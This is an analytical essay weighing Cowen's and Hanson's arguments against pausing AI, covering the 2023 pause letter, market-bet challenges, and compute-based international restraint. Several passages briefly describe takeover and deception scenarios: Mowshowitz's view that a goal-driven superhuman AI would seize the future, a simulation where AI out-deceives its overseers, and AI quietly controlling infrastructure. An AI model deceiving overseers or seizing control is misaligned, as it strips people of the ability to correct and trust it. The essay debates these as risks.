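# Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson on why AI cannot or should not be stopped

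## What were Cowen and Hanson answering in 2023?

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson are economists at George Mason University. Since 2023 both have argued, mostly in blog posts and magazine essays, against halting or slowing the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Cowen thinks development will continue whatever AI's critics want, and that continuing is the better choice anyway. Hanson thinks the catastrophe people fear is unlikely, that engineers will design better controls once they face real problems, and that such fear could end progress for good.

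According to Athenaeum Review's contributor profile, *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen chairs the Mercatus Center, a research centre at the university, and wrote columns for the New York Times and Bloomberg before moving to The Free Press, an online news outlet. He and his colleague Alex Tabarrok write the economics blog Marginal Revolution, where his best-known essay on AI first appeared. He also founded the grant programme Emergent Ventures, through which he has funded some AI safety research.

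Hanson writes the blog Overcoming Bias. His book *The Age of Em* is about "ems", emulations of human brains that run on artificial hardware and that people could copy, speed up and improve. He analyses AI with ordinary economics, treating it sometimes as a kind of worker and sometimes as a kind of machine.

Cowen and Hanson both expect AI to have large effects. Cowen calls it a transformational advance and compares it to the printing press. Hanson expects the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, to start doubling every few months at some point in the next few centuries, with AI as the most likely cause. They disagree with people who expect equally large effects and conclude that AI development should stop.

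Those people fear existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They mostly expect it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. Some stricter definitions require AGI to match the best human performers. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as its makers and users intend. The worry is that companies' ability to build powerful systems is improving faster than anyone's ability to align them.

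A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown, by law or agreement, in building more capable AI, whether for months or indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a later review of the debate, distinguishes between a simple pause, a "surgical" pause that saves the six months for just before dangerous AI arrives, and a regulatory pause that comes with a plan for what to do next. Someone could sensibly oppose one of these and support another.

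### March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT late in 2022, and rival companies hurried to release their own products. On 3 March 2023 Hanson published "AI Risk, Again" on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems had "spooked a great many", and that his Twitter feed was full of people calling the companies behind them irresponsible and asking for regulation to slow or stop AI until researchers knew how to control it. He had written about AI risk many times before and thought it was time to restate his position.

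Much of the post is about a scenario Hanson calls "foom", in which one small AI project stumbles on an extremely potent improvement and its system suddenly grows more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Hanson grants that this is logically possible but considers it very unlikely. He had argued about AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist on the subject, well before 2023, and a commenter on the post asked for a rematch of their "classic" debate.

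OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March, so Hanson's post came before both GPT-4 and any open letter. OpenAI also published a system card for the model, describing its risks and the steps taken against them. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, cited that card as a reason to stop, arguing that no single company could identify and mitigate all the harms of such systems.

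Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) was almost certainly not a reply to the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), even though the letter is dated earlier. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and is dated 22 March. Cowen published his essay on Marginal Revolution on 27 March.

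On 22 March the letter was not yet public. The Future of Life Institute was still gathering signatures under embargo, and it later explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the text on social media too early. The earliest public trace seems to be a forum post by Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, time-stamped 04:04 on 29 March, which was probably still the evening of 28 March in California. Kahn (2023) reported the story in Fortune at 6:34 a.m. Eastern time on 29 March, when the letter had more than 1,100 signatures. By then Cowen's essay had been up for more than a day. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) had recommended it on Twitter on 28 March, though he disagreed with Cowen's premise that radical technological change was only now beginning.

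Cowen could have heard about the letter privately, since the institute had been approaching possible signatories. But in his Marginal Revolution essay he doesn't mention a letter, an institute or a six-month period. He mentions "Eliezer" twice, by first name only, once as the example of an extreme pessimist. He also mocks LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI risk took shape. Cowen was answering a mood and a school of thought. He argued that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, and that the long calm Americans were used to was ending in any case.

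### Two requests, one modest and one not

In the letter, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

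The letter's stated reasons included near-term worries, such as propaganda and job losses, as well as fears that nonhuman minds might one day replace people and that we might lose control of civilization. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad of the letter overall, but in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, his long round-up of the reactions, he complained that these two kinds of worry call for very different responses.

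The proposed moratorium would still have let companies sell their existing systems and make them more accurate and reliable. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute suggested that the limit might be set by the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers treat as a fair proxy for the resulting system's power. It cited the precedent of biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) in the 1970s and then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on rules. Signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

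Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on alignment since 2001, did not sign the letter. Time magazine published his essay on 29 March, the day the letter became news. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter was understating the problem and "asking for too little to solve it".

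Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of specialised chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He argued that humanity normally learns from failed first attempts, but that a failed first attempt at superhuman AI would kill everyone. He thought making such AI safe could easily take thirty years.

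These proposals differ so much that an argument against one may not apply to the other. A six-month pause on larger training runs would have few drawbacks and, by Yudkowsky's own account, would achieve little. An indefinite ban backed by airstrikes would need a degree of international control that the institute had not proposed.

### The replies

Cowen answered the letter within days. In *The permanent pause?* on Marginal Revolution (2023), he quoted the passage on regulators, audits and liability, and conceded that few people object to such things. But he asked how long these would take, whether regulation works well even in simpler fields, and why the signatories showed so little awareness of how politics operates. He recalled an old Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. In his 3 April Bloomberg column, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), he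 warned that a slowdown would politicize AI, damage national security and drive talent away from American companies. He also asked what proof would ever be enough to let work resume.

Mowshowitz, who described Cowen as the "de facto opposition leader", objected that the pause was not a government programme, since the institute was asking a handful of labs to hold off by agreement. He was right about the first step, but the institute had also asked governments to act if the labs did not, and it wanted permanent new regulators, so questions about politics were fair. Cowen also had a point about timing. The institute admitted on 31 March that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and said it hoped the pause would help to build the political will for them.

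Hanson opposed the letter on Twitter, saying that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety. This was close to Yudkowsky's view, though Hanson did not want such a pause. His full reply, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, appeared in Quillette on 14 April. It names the institute's petition and Yudkowsky's essay in the same paragraph, and the magazine's summary calls a moratorium misguided. Most of the essay goes through separate fears, from those Hanson finds reasonable to those he finds overwrought. He describes the petition as demanding a moratorium on "AI research progress". That is too broad, because the institute had said in the letter that it did not mean AI development in general.

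Hanson also defended his side against Jaan Tallinn in "Should We Pause A.I.?", a debate hosted by the libertarian magazine Reason. Reason's *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson* introduces Tallinn as a co-creator of Skype and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had organized the letter.

Others also criticized the letter, including some who shared few of Cowen and Hanson's premises. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported on 31 March that four researchers whose work the institute had cited were unhappy with the letter. Other critics complained that talk of far-off dangers drew attention away from harms that AI was already doing. Cowen and Hanson instead addressed the far-off dangers and disputed what followed from them.

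In early May The Free Press reprinted Cowen's March essay as "There Is No Turning Back on AI". The text was nearly unchanged, with small additions such as an explanation of AGI as AI so good that it is "indistinguishable from human intelligence", but the setting had changed a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had quit Google that week and was saying that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Many readers must have first seen Cowen's essay there, after the letter and Yudkowsky and beside the news about Hinton, and could naturally have read it as an answer to all three. On 15 May, in the EconTalk podcast episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen said that the worriers still owed everyone a more convincing argument and were too ready to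 give the state more power over a risk that was far from certain.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

The editor who introduced the reprint summed up Cowen's argument as saying that AI "cannot and will not be stopped". This covers only the feasibility claim, that AI development cannot be stopped. Cowen's argument also includes the desirability claim, that AI development should not be stopped even if it could be. A person can consistently hold either claim without the other, for example by thinking that a pause would be wise but unachievable. In the arguments of 2023, people often made both claims together. Bailey (2023) called the pause "a Bad Idea" that "Won't Work Anyway" in the headline of *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*

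A person can oppose a pause and still support other precautions. Cowen supports work on alignment, and Hanson would plausibly extend liability law to cases where an AI's failure hurts outsiders more than the organization that made the AI.

Cowen argues both that AI should not be stopped and that it cannot be. In the Marginal Revolution essay he writes that "we should take the plunge" and that "we already have taken the plunge". Hanson mainly argues that AI should not be stopped. In his Overcoming Bias post he fears that regulation could stop it, as he thinks regulation kept nuclear power from reaching most of its potential.

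## Does ignorance about AI's future favour going ahead?

Cowen's case for going ahead starts from how little anyone can know about AI's future. In his March 2023 essay, he argues that Americans alive today have lived in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no radical new technology arrived. He thinks AI is now changing the last of these, and that American dominance is under strain and may end too, depending on how Ukraine and Taiwan fare. In his view, hardly anyone is ready for this, so nearly everything people say about AI, hopeful or gloomy, is a way of coping.

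Cowen says that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would change, and that the same was true of fossil fuels and fire. People can forecast the short-run effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not the later ones. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps the religious wars of the seventeenth century. Cowen would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat".

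Cowen concludes from this that every specific scenario for AI's long-run future is unlikely, a view he calls radical agnosticism. Human extinction is one of those scenarios, a "distant possibility" like any other. He therefore declines to argue with people who fear it on their own terms.

He also has a theory about why clever people end up worried. He argues that destruction is easier than creation, and much easier to describe. Someone who imagines the far future from scratch will struggle to see how everything fits together, but can describe destruction in one word, "boom!" So the longer people argue, the gloomier they get, and at some point their "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" should pull them back. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets produce an order nobody planned, and the philosopher Karl Popper denied that anyone can predict the course of history. Cowen's warning about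 bias is reasonable, and it gives a reason to make a gloomy forecast less gloomy. But it doesn't establish by how much, and people who build and sell AI have biases in the other direction.

Cowen considers the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He replies that the old stability is ending anyway, so people can only choose whether to get something in return for the upheaval. He says AI would give them cheap and plentiful intelligence, help against other existential risks, and perhaps a longer period of American leadership over China. He finishes with an appeal to character, asking what kind of civilization lacks the self-confidence to face "a big dose of more intelligence". He still wants people to work on alignment, as they work on improving every other technology.

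### Two replies

The blogger Scott Alexander called this reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because we have no idea how it will go. He looked for a sounder argument in Cowen's text, came up with three candidates and rejected them all.

Perhaps Cowen means that things rarely kill off humanity, so we should assume a low risk until someone proves otherwise. Alexander asks us to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, an event for which nobody has a base rate. For AI, one could count the hundred or so major inventions since farming, none of which killed everyone, and get a risk near zero, or count the dozen or so times a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor, and get a risk near 100 percent. The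 second count is rough at best, but Alexander is still right that the estimate depends on which comparison one chooses, and Cowen never defends his choice.

Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But then anybody could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking up more stories about friendly aliens. Finally, he may mean that an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the matter.

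Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost any number. He goes too far when he adds that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a 50 percent probability. Extinction, a golden age and something in between can't each have a 50 percent chance, so his rule has the same defect as counting scenarios.

Alexander also skips a step in Cowen's argument. His long quotation goes straight from the claim that AI risk should not impress anyone to "So we should take the plunge", leaving out the plane and the end of stability. Alexander is right that Cowen infers from ignorance that extinction is unlikely, but he doesn't address Cowen's separate reason for going ahead.

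Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Cowen's essay almost paragraph by paragraph. He shares Cowen's enthusiasm for nearly every past technology and considered the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable. He disagrees with Cowen about AI that exceeds human intelligence, because he thinks it would be more than a tool. If people make something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself, and then give it goals, he expects it to take control of the future by default. He thinks people can predict this without knowing the details, just as someone early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that the industrial powers would dominate everyone else without foreseeing any later invention. In his view, many different scenarios end in extinction, while good outcomes need particular things to go right.

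He even argues that ignorance counts against going ahead. If we know nothing about what a superhuman mind would want, most of the things it might want leave no room for us. That goes too far the other way, because companies train AI systems on human writing and try to make them useful to customers, rather than picking a mind at random from all possible ones. Whether this is enough to make them safe is a question for alignment research, and neither side can settle it by appealing to ignorance.

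Mowshowitz says more simply that he would stay off the plane and work on air safety, even if he had to fly eventually. He also notes that printing spread so slowly that most Europeans between 1440 and the Reformation would hardly have noticed it. As for self-confidence, he wants a civilization that wants to survive. If rivalry with China left no choice, he would still want people to go ahead knowing the odds, rather than treat an undefined risk as almost zero.

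Cowen seems never to have answered either man directly.

### Can an agnostic expect the good to win?

Early in the same essay, Cowen predicts that the good from this technological upheaval "will considerably outweigh the bad". If nobody can predict the medium-term effects of a radical technology, it's hard to see how he can know this.

Cowen could say that he is forecasting the overall balance, which may be easier to predict than any single event. An investor can expect the stock market to rise over thirty years without knowing which companies will do well. But Mowshowitz makes the same kind of forecast when he says that many different paths lead to disaster, so Cowen can't make one himself while ruling them out for others. He could also base his forecast on the record of fire, printing and fossil fuels, but then he is using a base rate and needs to give Alexander a reason for choosing that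 one. The record is also bound to show no human extinctions, since nobody would have survived to write about one.

Cowen hasn't been consistently agnostic outside the essay either. In an interview with the magazine The Point from before GPT-4's release, he dismissed the idea of AI destroying the world. He said it had no means of doing so in the physical world, and "It doesn't think." These are claims about how AI works, the sort of detail he later told readers not to obsess over. If they were grounds for calm in early 2023, an AI that could reason and act in the world would be grounds for concern.

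More recently he has made numerical forecasts. According to a keynote description reposted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects "human bottlenecks" to limit AI's effect to a rise in growth from about 2 percent to 2.5 percent. Over thirty years that would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be. This forecast is modest but fairly specific, since it excludes the explosive growth that many optimists and worriers expect. According to the Cato Institute, he has also signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring both "untold riches" and large-scale job displacement. These forecasts are sensible enough, but by making them he has given up the claim that nobody can say anything about the next few decades.

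A strict agnostic would have to drop the prediction that the good will win. Cowen's case for going ahead would then depend on his answer about the plane.

### If stability is ending anyway

That answer is partly circular. Cowen says we are losing a stability that consisted of American dominance and the absence of radical technology. His main reason for thinking the second is ending is AI itself, though he mentions biomedicine as another possible cause. Saying that the technological calm will end whatever we do therefore assumes that AI will go ahead whatever we do. This is the feasibility claim, which needs its own defence.

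The decline of American power could bring terrible wars, but a world with those wars and a dangerous AI is worse than a world with the wars alone. Upheaval from one source is no reason to accept more from another, unless the new source makes the first less dangerous. Cowen does say that AI can help with other existential risks, so his argument can work, but only if AI reduces those risks by more than the risk it adds.

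Let *r* be the chance that something other than AI ruins humanity if AI development pauses, and *s* the same chance if development goes ahead. Let *a* be the chance that AI itself ruins humanity if development goes ahead. If the dangers are independent, going ahead carries a total risk of *s* + *a*(1 − *s*), which is lower than *r* only when *a* is less than (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). Suppose AI would cut the other risks from 3 percent to 1 percent. Going ahead would then make humanity safer only if AI's own risk were below about 2 percent. If AI's own risk were 33 percent, Alexander's figure, going ahead would be safer only if the other risks during a pause exceeded 33 percent, even if AI would remove all of them. These figures are illustrative, and they favour the pause by assuming that it removes AI's own risk entirely.

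Cowen could reply that survival isn't the only thing that counts, and that large benefits justify some extra risk. Many people would agree. But how much extra risk the benefits justify depends on how likely disaster is, and he has declined to give a number for that.

### Who has to prove what?

Since 2023 Cowen has mostly responded to this by asking the other side for its evidence. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, transcribes the passage from his May 2023 EconTalk interview. He said he had asked well-informed people for any mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. He noted that scientists have many models of COVID and climate change, which they test against data, but after twenty years of serious discussion about AI he could not find "a single model done". He invited people worried about AI to "join the discourse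 of science".

One commenter on the post pointed to an earlier model by Carlsmith, which treats disaster as a chain of steps that must all happen, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems get better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. He or she sent it to Cowen, and the two agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". A third objected that with uncertainty this radical, any mathematical model would be what Hayek called a "pretense of knowledge". Cowen himself might have made that objection two months earlier.

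The two positions are compatible if Cowen means that nobody can foresee these things, and that anyone who claims to should explain their reasoning. That's a fair rule for scientific debate, though it applies equally to his own forecast that the good will win. It's a poor rule for deciding what to do, because people take precautions against many dangers they can't model well.

Economists have since done some of the modelling. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a range of scenarios, including extinction, to find how much existential risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. It concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety. Cowen wanted to know how the disaster would come about, which the paper mostly does not address.

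In a May 2023 column, reprinted by Jewish World Review, Cowen compared the AI scientists then calling for a pause, including Hinton, to public-health officials who put safety above every other goal. He feared that people were about to trust "the wrong experts" again. Technical skill may well be a poor guide to AI's social effects, but a radical agnostic like Cowen cannot say which experts to trust instead.

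### The market challenge

Cowen also demands that people who worry about AI bet on their beliefs. He thinks those who expect it to do enormous damage should want to short the market, which means betting that prices will fall. The demand dates back to at least November 2024, when an essay quoted in Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) discussed it.

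Cowen pressed the point in August 2026, after the science writer Tom Chivers objected that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it would kill everyone. Shorting, Chivers said, would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that Chivers could keep his shares and also buy "out-of-the-money puts". A put is a contract that lets its owner sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts and treating it as insurance. He argued that most bad scenarios include a stage of great worry and catastrophe when the puts would pay, well before everyone dies. He suspected that worriers don't buy them because deep down they expect things to turn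 out all right.

Some people worried about AI answered that by the time anyone grew alarmed, AI systems would already control the infrastructure. Cowen called this absurd in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026). Since the people making the argument are already alarmed, he asked why nobody else would notice as the incidents piled up. He also asked how they can know now about an end that will be so sudden and secret. The second question is a good one for anyone who is very confident of such an end, but it has less force against someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a sudden end is one way it could happen.

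Matthew Yglesias (2026) gave a better reply that September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He points out that people who fear AI believe both that it will become transformative and that this carries a real chance of extinction, while investors care mostly about the first belief. Worriers have given him bullish tips, such as buying Nvidia shares or taking a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommended call options on index funds, which pay if the market soars. In market terms, the opposite of the worriers' view is "it's all a bubble", though he finds it a little embarrassing that their position is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

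Cowen had already dismissed such evidence, because shares earn a normal return even for people who are wrong about AI. He's right that owning shares proves little and that one can own both shares and puts. But whether the puts are worth buying depends little on the chance of extinction. Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $50 if the market crashes within a year. Ignoring its extra value as insurance, it's a good buy only if there's more than a 2 percent chance of a crash in that year that leaves people alive to collect. Someone who expects a long boom and then a sudden loss of control could share Alexander's 33 percent estimate and still sensibly buy none. Cowen's advice to buy puts is sound only for worriers who expect visible disasters first. Those who don't take it may be insincere, or they may be like the many people who fear nuclear war but have never changed their pension plans.

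Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* why observers can learn little about extinction risk from market prices. An asset's price is the average of its possible future payoffs, each weighted by how much investors would value the money in that future. Nobody values money after extinction, so payoffs in that future have zero weight. Suppose one asset costs $100 and another $50, both pay out on the same future date, and investors come to see a 20 percent chance of extinction before then. If nothing else changes, the prices fall to $80 and $40. The first asset is still worth twice as much as the second, so an observer can't infer the 20 percent chance by comparing their prices.

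Interest rates look more promising, because people who expect to die have less reason to save, and lower saving raises rates. But people who expect to be much richer also save less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) showed that under standard theory either belief would raise real interest rates, so a high rate could reflect either one. Share prices have a similar problem. According to *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), the risk of extinction is highest in the futures where AI brings explosive growth, so fear of extinction partly cancels the premium that investors pay for AI stocks.

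Actual movements in interest rates are even harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In a simple model, this would mean that after the average release investors either expected slower growth in consumption or put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless plenty) about 0.1 percentage points lower. The fall could also have other causes, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save more, or better prospects for the government's finances.

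An earlier version of the study, on releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with one word, "No". In the July 2026 version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi conclude from the same kind of fall that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

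## Can governments and companies stop AI?

Cowen's answer about the plane assumes that AI development will continue whatever anyone decides. In his March 2023 essay, he supported this mostly by pointing to other countries. If Americans waited, he argued, they would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, presumably because Chinese companies would build the powerful systems instead. He also saw no prospect of everyone agreeing to wait, because governments couldn't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

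These arguments are about what other countries would do, so they don't show that the American government would be unable to stop AI development in the United States, where most of the leading companies are. On that point, Cowen says only that Americans "designed/tolerated" a decentralized society so that they could take such plunges.

His list of failures is also selective. Governments have agreed to ban chemical weapons, and many let international inspectors into their nuclear plants. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a forum essay, describes varied cases in which countries delayed or gave up technologies, including some that had looked strategically valuable and almost inevitable. People probably underestimate how often this happens, because a technology that nobody deployed is hard to study. The essay adds that these cases don't show restraint would be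 easy or wise for AGI.

### Two columns and a statement

Cowen wrote about the rivalry again in a March 2026 column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". The Free Press summarised it below the headline by saying that the government may be tempted to put brakes on AI, but "our enemies won't". In the closing passage, which he posted on his blog Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen writes that the biggest risk comes from governments rather than AI companies, because the government with the most powerful AI may become "the bad guy itself". He is thinking of the American government, and gives the Vietnam War as an example of the harm it can do. He wants to speed up AI under capitalism and buy military systems prudently, with some of the anti-war distrust of the 1960s and '70s as a precaution. In 2023 he had counted longer American dominance among AI's benefits, but by 2026 he was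 also worried about what an unconstrained America would do with that dominance.

When a friend asked in a group chat in August what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered "Not much." He explained in a column for The Free Press that he sees a clear path to further progress. Economic and political circumstances will affect the speed, but he expects "the logic of artificial intelligence" to matter more than anything else. He accepts that AI may be in a financial bubble and that one or more big companies might go bankrupt. But Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and builders kept building homes after the housing crash, so he expects the foundation on which companies build AI models to survive too.

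That is a good reason to think a crash wouldn't end AI. It is little evidence about whether a law could, since nobody had forbidden Amazon to sell books. The housing example also weakens his case that AI can't be slowed. American builders started fewer than a third as many homes in 2009 as in 2005, and the industry took many years to recover. A similar fall in AI spending would slow AI significantly, even if every data centre stayed open. Cowen's friend had asked about both stopping and slowing AI, and "not much" is a much better answer about stopping it.

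A month before this column, Cowen had signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement about AI's next ten years that calls for urgent action. Its organisers, four economists, released it on 13 July with more than 200 signatures, sixteen of them from Nobel laureates. The statement says AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI so that it complements people. It names no risk beyond job losses and does not call for anyone to halt or slow anything. Signing it is therefore largely consistent with thinking AI is unstoppable, since that view gives people more reason to prepare.

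The signatories had different aims. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, the organisers won broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed because he wants to redirect the industry away from AGI, which he regards as a programme for displacing people from meaningful work. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution did not think the statement was harmless. He was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. If Cochrane is right about nuclear power, governments can stop a technology, as Hanson fears. Cowen's signature commits him to less than Acemoglu's does, but it still commits him to the view that policy can affect AI's direction.

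### What is a lead over China worth?

Cowen had given a fuller account of the rivalry that February, in a podcast interview with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Sullivan's deputy Jon Finer. He told Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)*, that China would most likely stay about a year behind in AI but ahead in energy. He thinks leads are hard to keep because techniques spread quickly. No leading American company's model is much better than its rivals', and Chinese companies "distill" American models, which means training their own systems on those models' outputs.

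Sullivan asked about the theory that the first country to reach some threshold in AI will gain a decisive advantage. Cowen compared this to the atomic bomb, which the United States alone had for only a few years. A similar lead in AI might give Americans two or three years of confidence that they could defend Taiwan. Then China would catch up, and both sides would be back where they started at "a higher level of destructiveness". He didn't see how the United States could use AI to hold China back in the meantime, since China could disconnect its projects from global networks. He had supported the chip export controls that his hosts helped design, and would keep them, but he expects them to achieve less each year.

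All this makes it harder to believe that America could stop China, which supports the claim that AI can't be stopped. But it weakens the argument that America mustn't slow down. If a lead of two or three years is worth so little, losing a few months of it can't matter very much. And if leads are hard for America to keep, they should be hard for China too. Cowen said he would be "extremely uncomfortable" with China ahead, though he added that a leading China might cure cancer for everyone. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that the marginal benefits of American superiority in AI don't justify dropping the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to every other technology.

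Cowen also told his hosts that the smartest AI systems are Western in outlook, because most good training text is Western, and that it's hard to make them very different "without making them much stupider". He expects even a North Korean system to have a Western outlook. If he is right, that weakens his 2023 suggestion of a "more Chinese" alignment problem. He could answer that he was worried about who would control the systems, rather than about their opinions.

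He made two further predictions that don't fit easily with his 2023 position. He gave a 10 percent chance that China will "just decide not to do it", because the Communist Party may find AI too subversive. This means he thinks one of the two leading governments could stop AI development at home if it wanted to, though it doesn't contradict what he said about cooperation, since China would be acting alone. If China did stop, the United States would have a big lead and much less reason to hurry.

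He also expects America and China to work together against terrorist groups and troublesome smaller powers, perhaps including North Korea, much as America and the Soviet Union cooperated in the Second World War. A pause would differ because the two countries would have to restrain themselves rather than others. Still, in 2023 he had argued that there were no options because international institutions were weak. By 2026 he thought that rivals who distrust each other could cooperate against a shared danger without much help from the United Nations. People who want a pause think AI itself is such a danger, and Cowen now disagrees with them more about that than about how states behave.

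### How restraint might work

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) makes the fullest case that restraint is possible. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but writes in a personal capacity. He thinks that in some realistic futures, humanity survives only if it holds AI back for a while. Anyone who accepts this and still rejects all restraint has, in his words, a plan "to die" in those futures. He therefore wants governments and companies at least to develop the ability to restrain AI, even if they turn out not to need it.

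Carlsmith distinguishes between restraint by one developer and restraint by many. A company or country that is ahead can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety, but this gives it only as much time as the lead itself. It can also drop out of the race, but the others will go on without it. He thinks regulation could solve this problem among companies in the same country. A neutral body could refuse permission for the next step until a company had shown that the step was safe, much as regulators do with aircraft. He finds agreement between countries much harder, and admits that many people's main objection to the whole idea is that it will never happen.

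Carlsmith does question the usual picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He gives a hypothetical example where this isn't so. If your country is first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 percent. If both hold back, it falls to 10 percent, and the world that follows is some compromise between what the two sides want.

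Suppose extinction is worth 0 to your country, a world on its own terms 1, and the compromise *m*. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9*m*, so holding back is better whenever *m* is more than about 0.56. A country would have to dislike compromise a great deal to race under those conditions. But if the rival is racing, your country may want to race too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate provided the other does. Carlsmith points out that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in such a game, because a government that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race.

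The result depends on the size of the danger. If racing carried a 2 percent risk and mutual restraint a 1 percent risk, holding back would be better only if *m* were above about 0.99, so almost any preference for one's own side would justify racing. Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless and may not even want an agreement. Cowen's pessimism about cooperation is therefore well founded if governments share his view of the risk, but much less so if they come to share Carlsmith's.

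An agreement would also need a way to check that nobody cheats. Computing power is the most promising thing to monitor, because advanced AI needs huge data centres full of specialised chips, and a handful of firms, such as the chipmaker TSMC and its equipment supplier ASML, dominate the supply chain. Research on better algorithms is much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a leader stops, a follower with a fraction *f* of its computing power catches up after 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months. A follower with a tenth of the power would take a little over two years.

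*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A follower with 7 percent of the leader's computing power would need about two and a half years to catch up, or between about one and a half and four and a half years across the plausible range of the halving time. This estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and assumes that the follower knows the leader's methods and gets no more chips. Automated AI research could shorten the time. Even so, the chip gap suggests that Americans could slow down for some months without losing the lead to China, but a halt lasting decades would need much more than control over chips.

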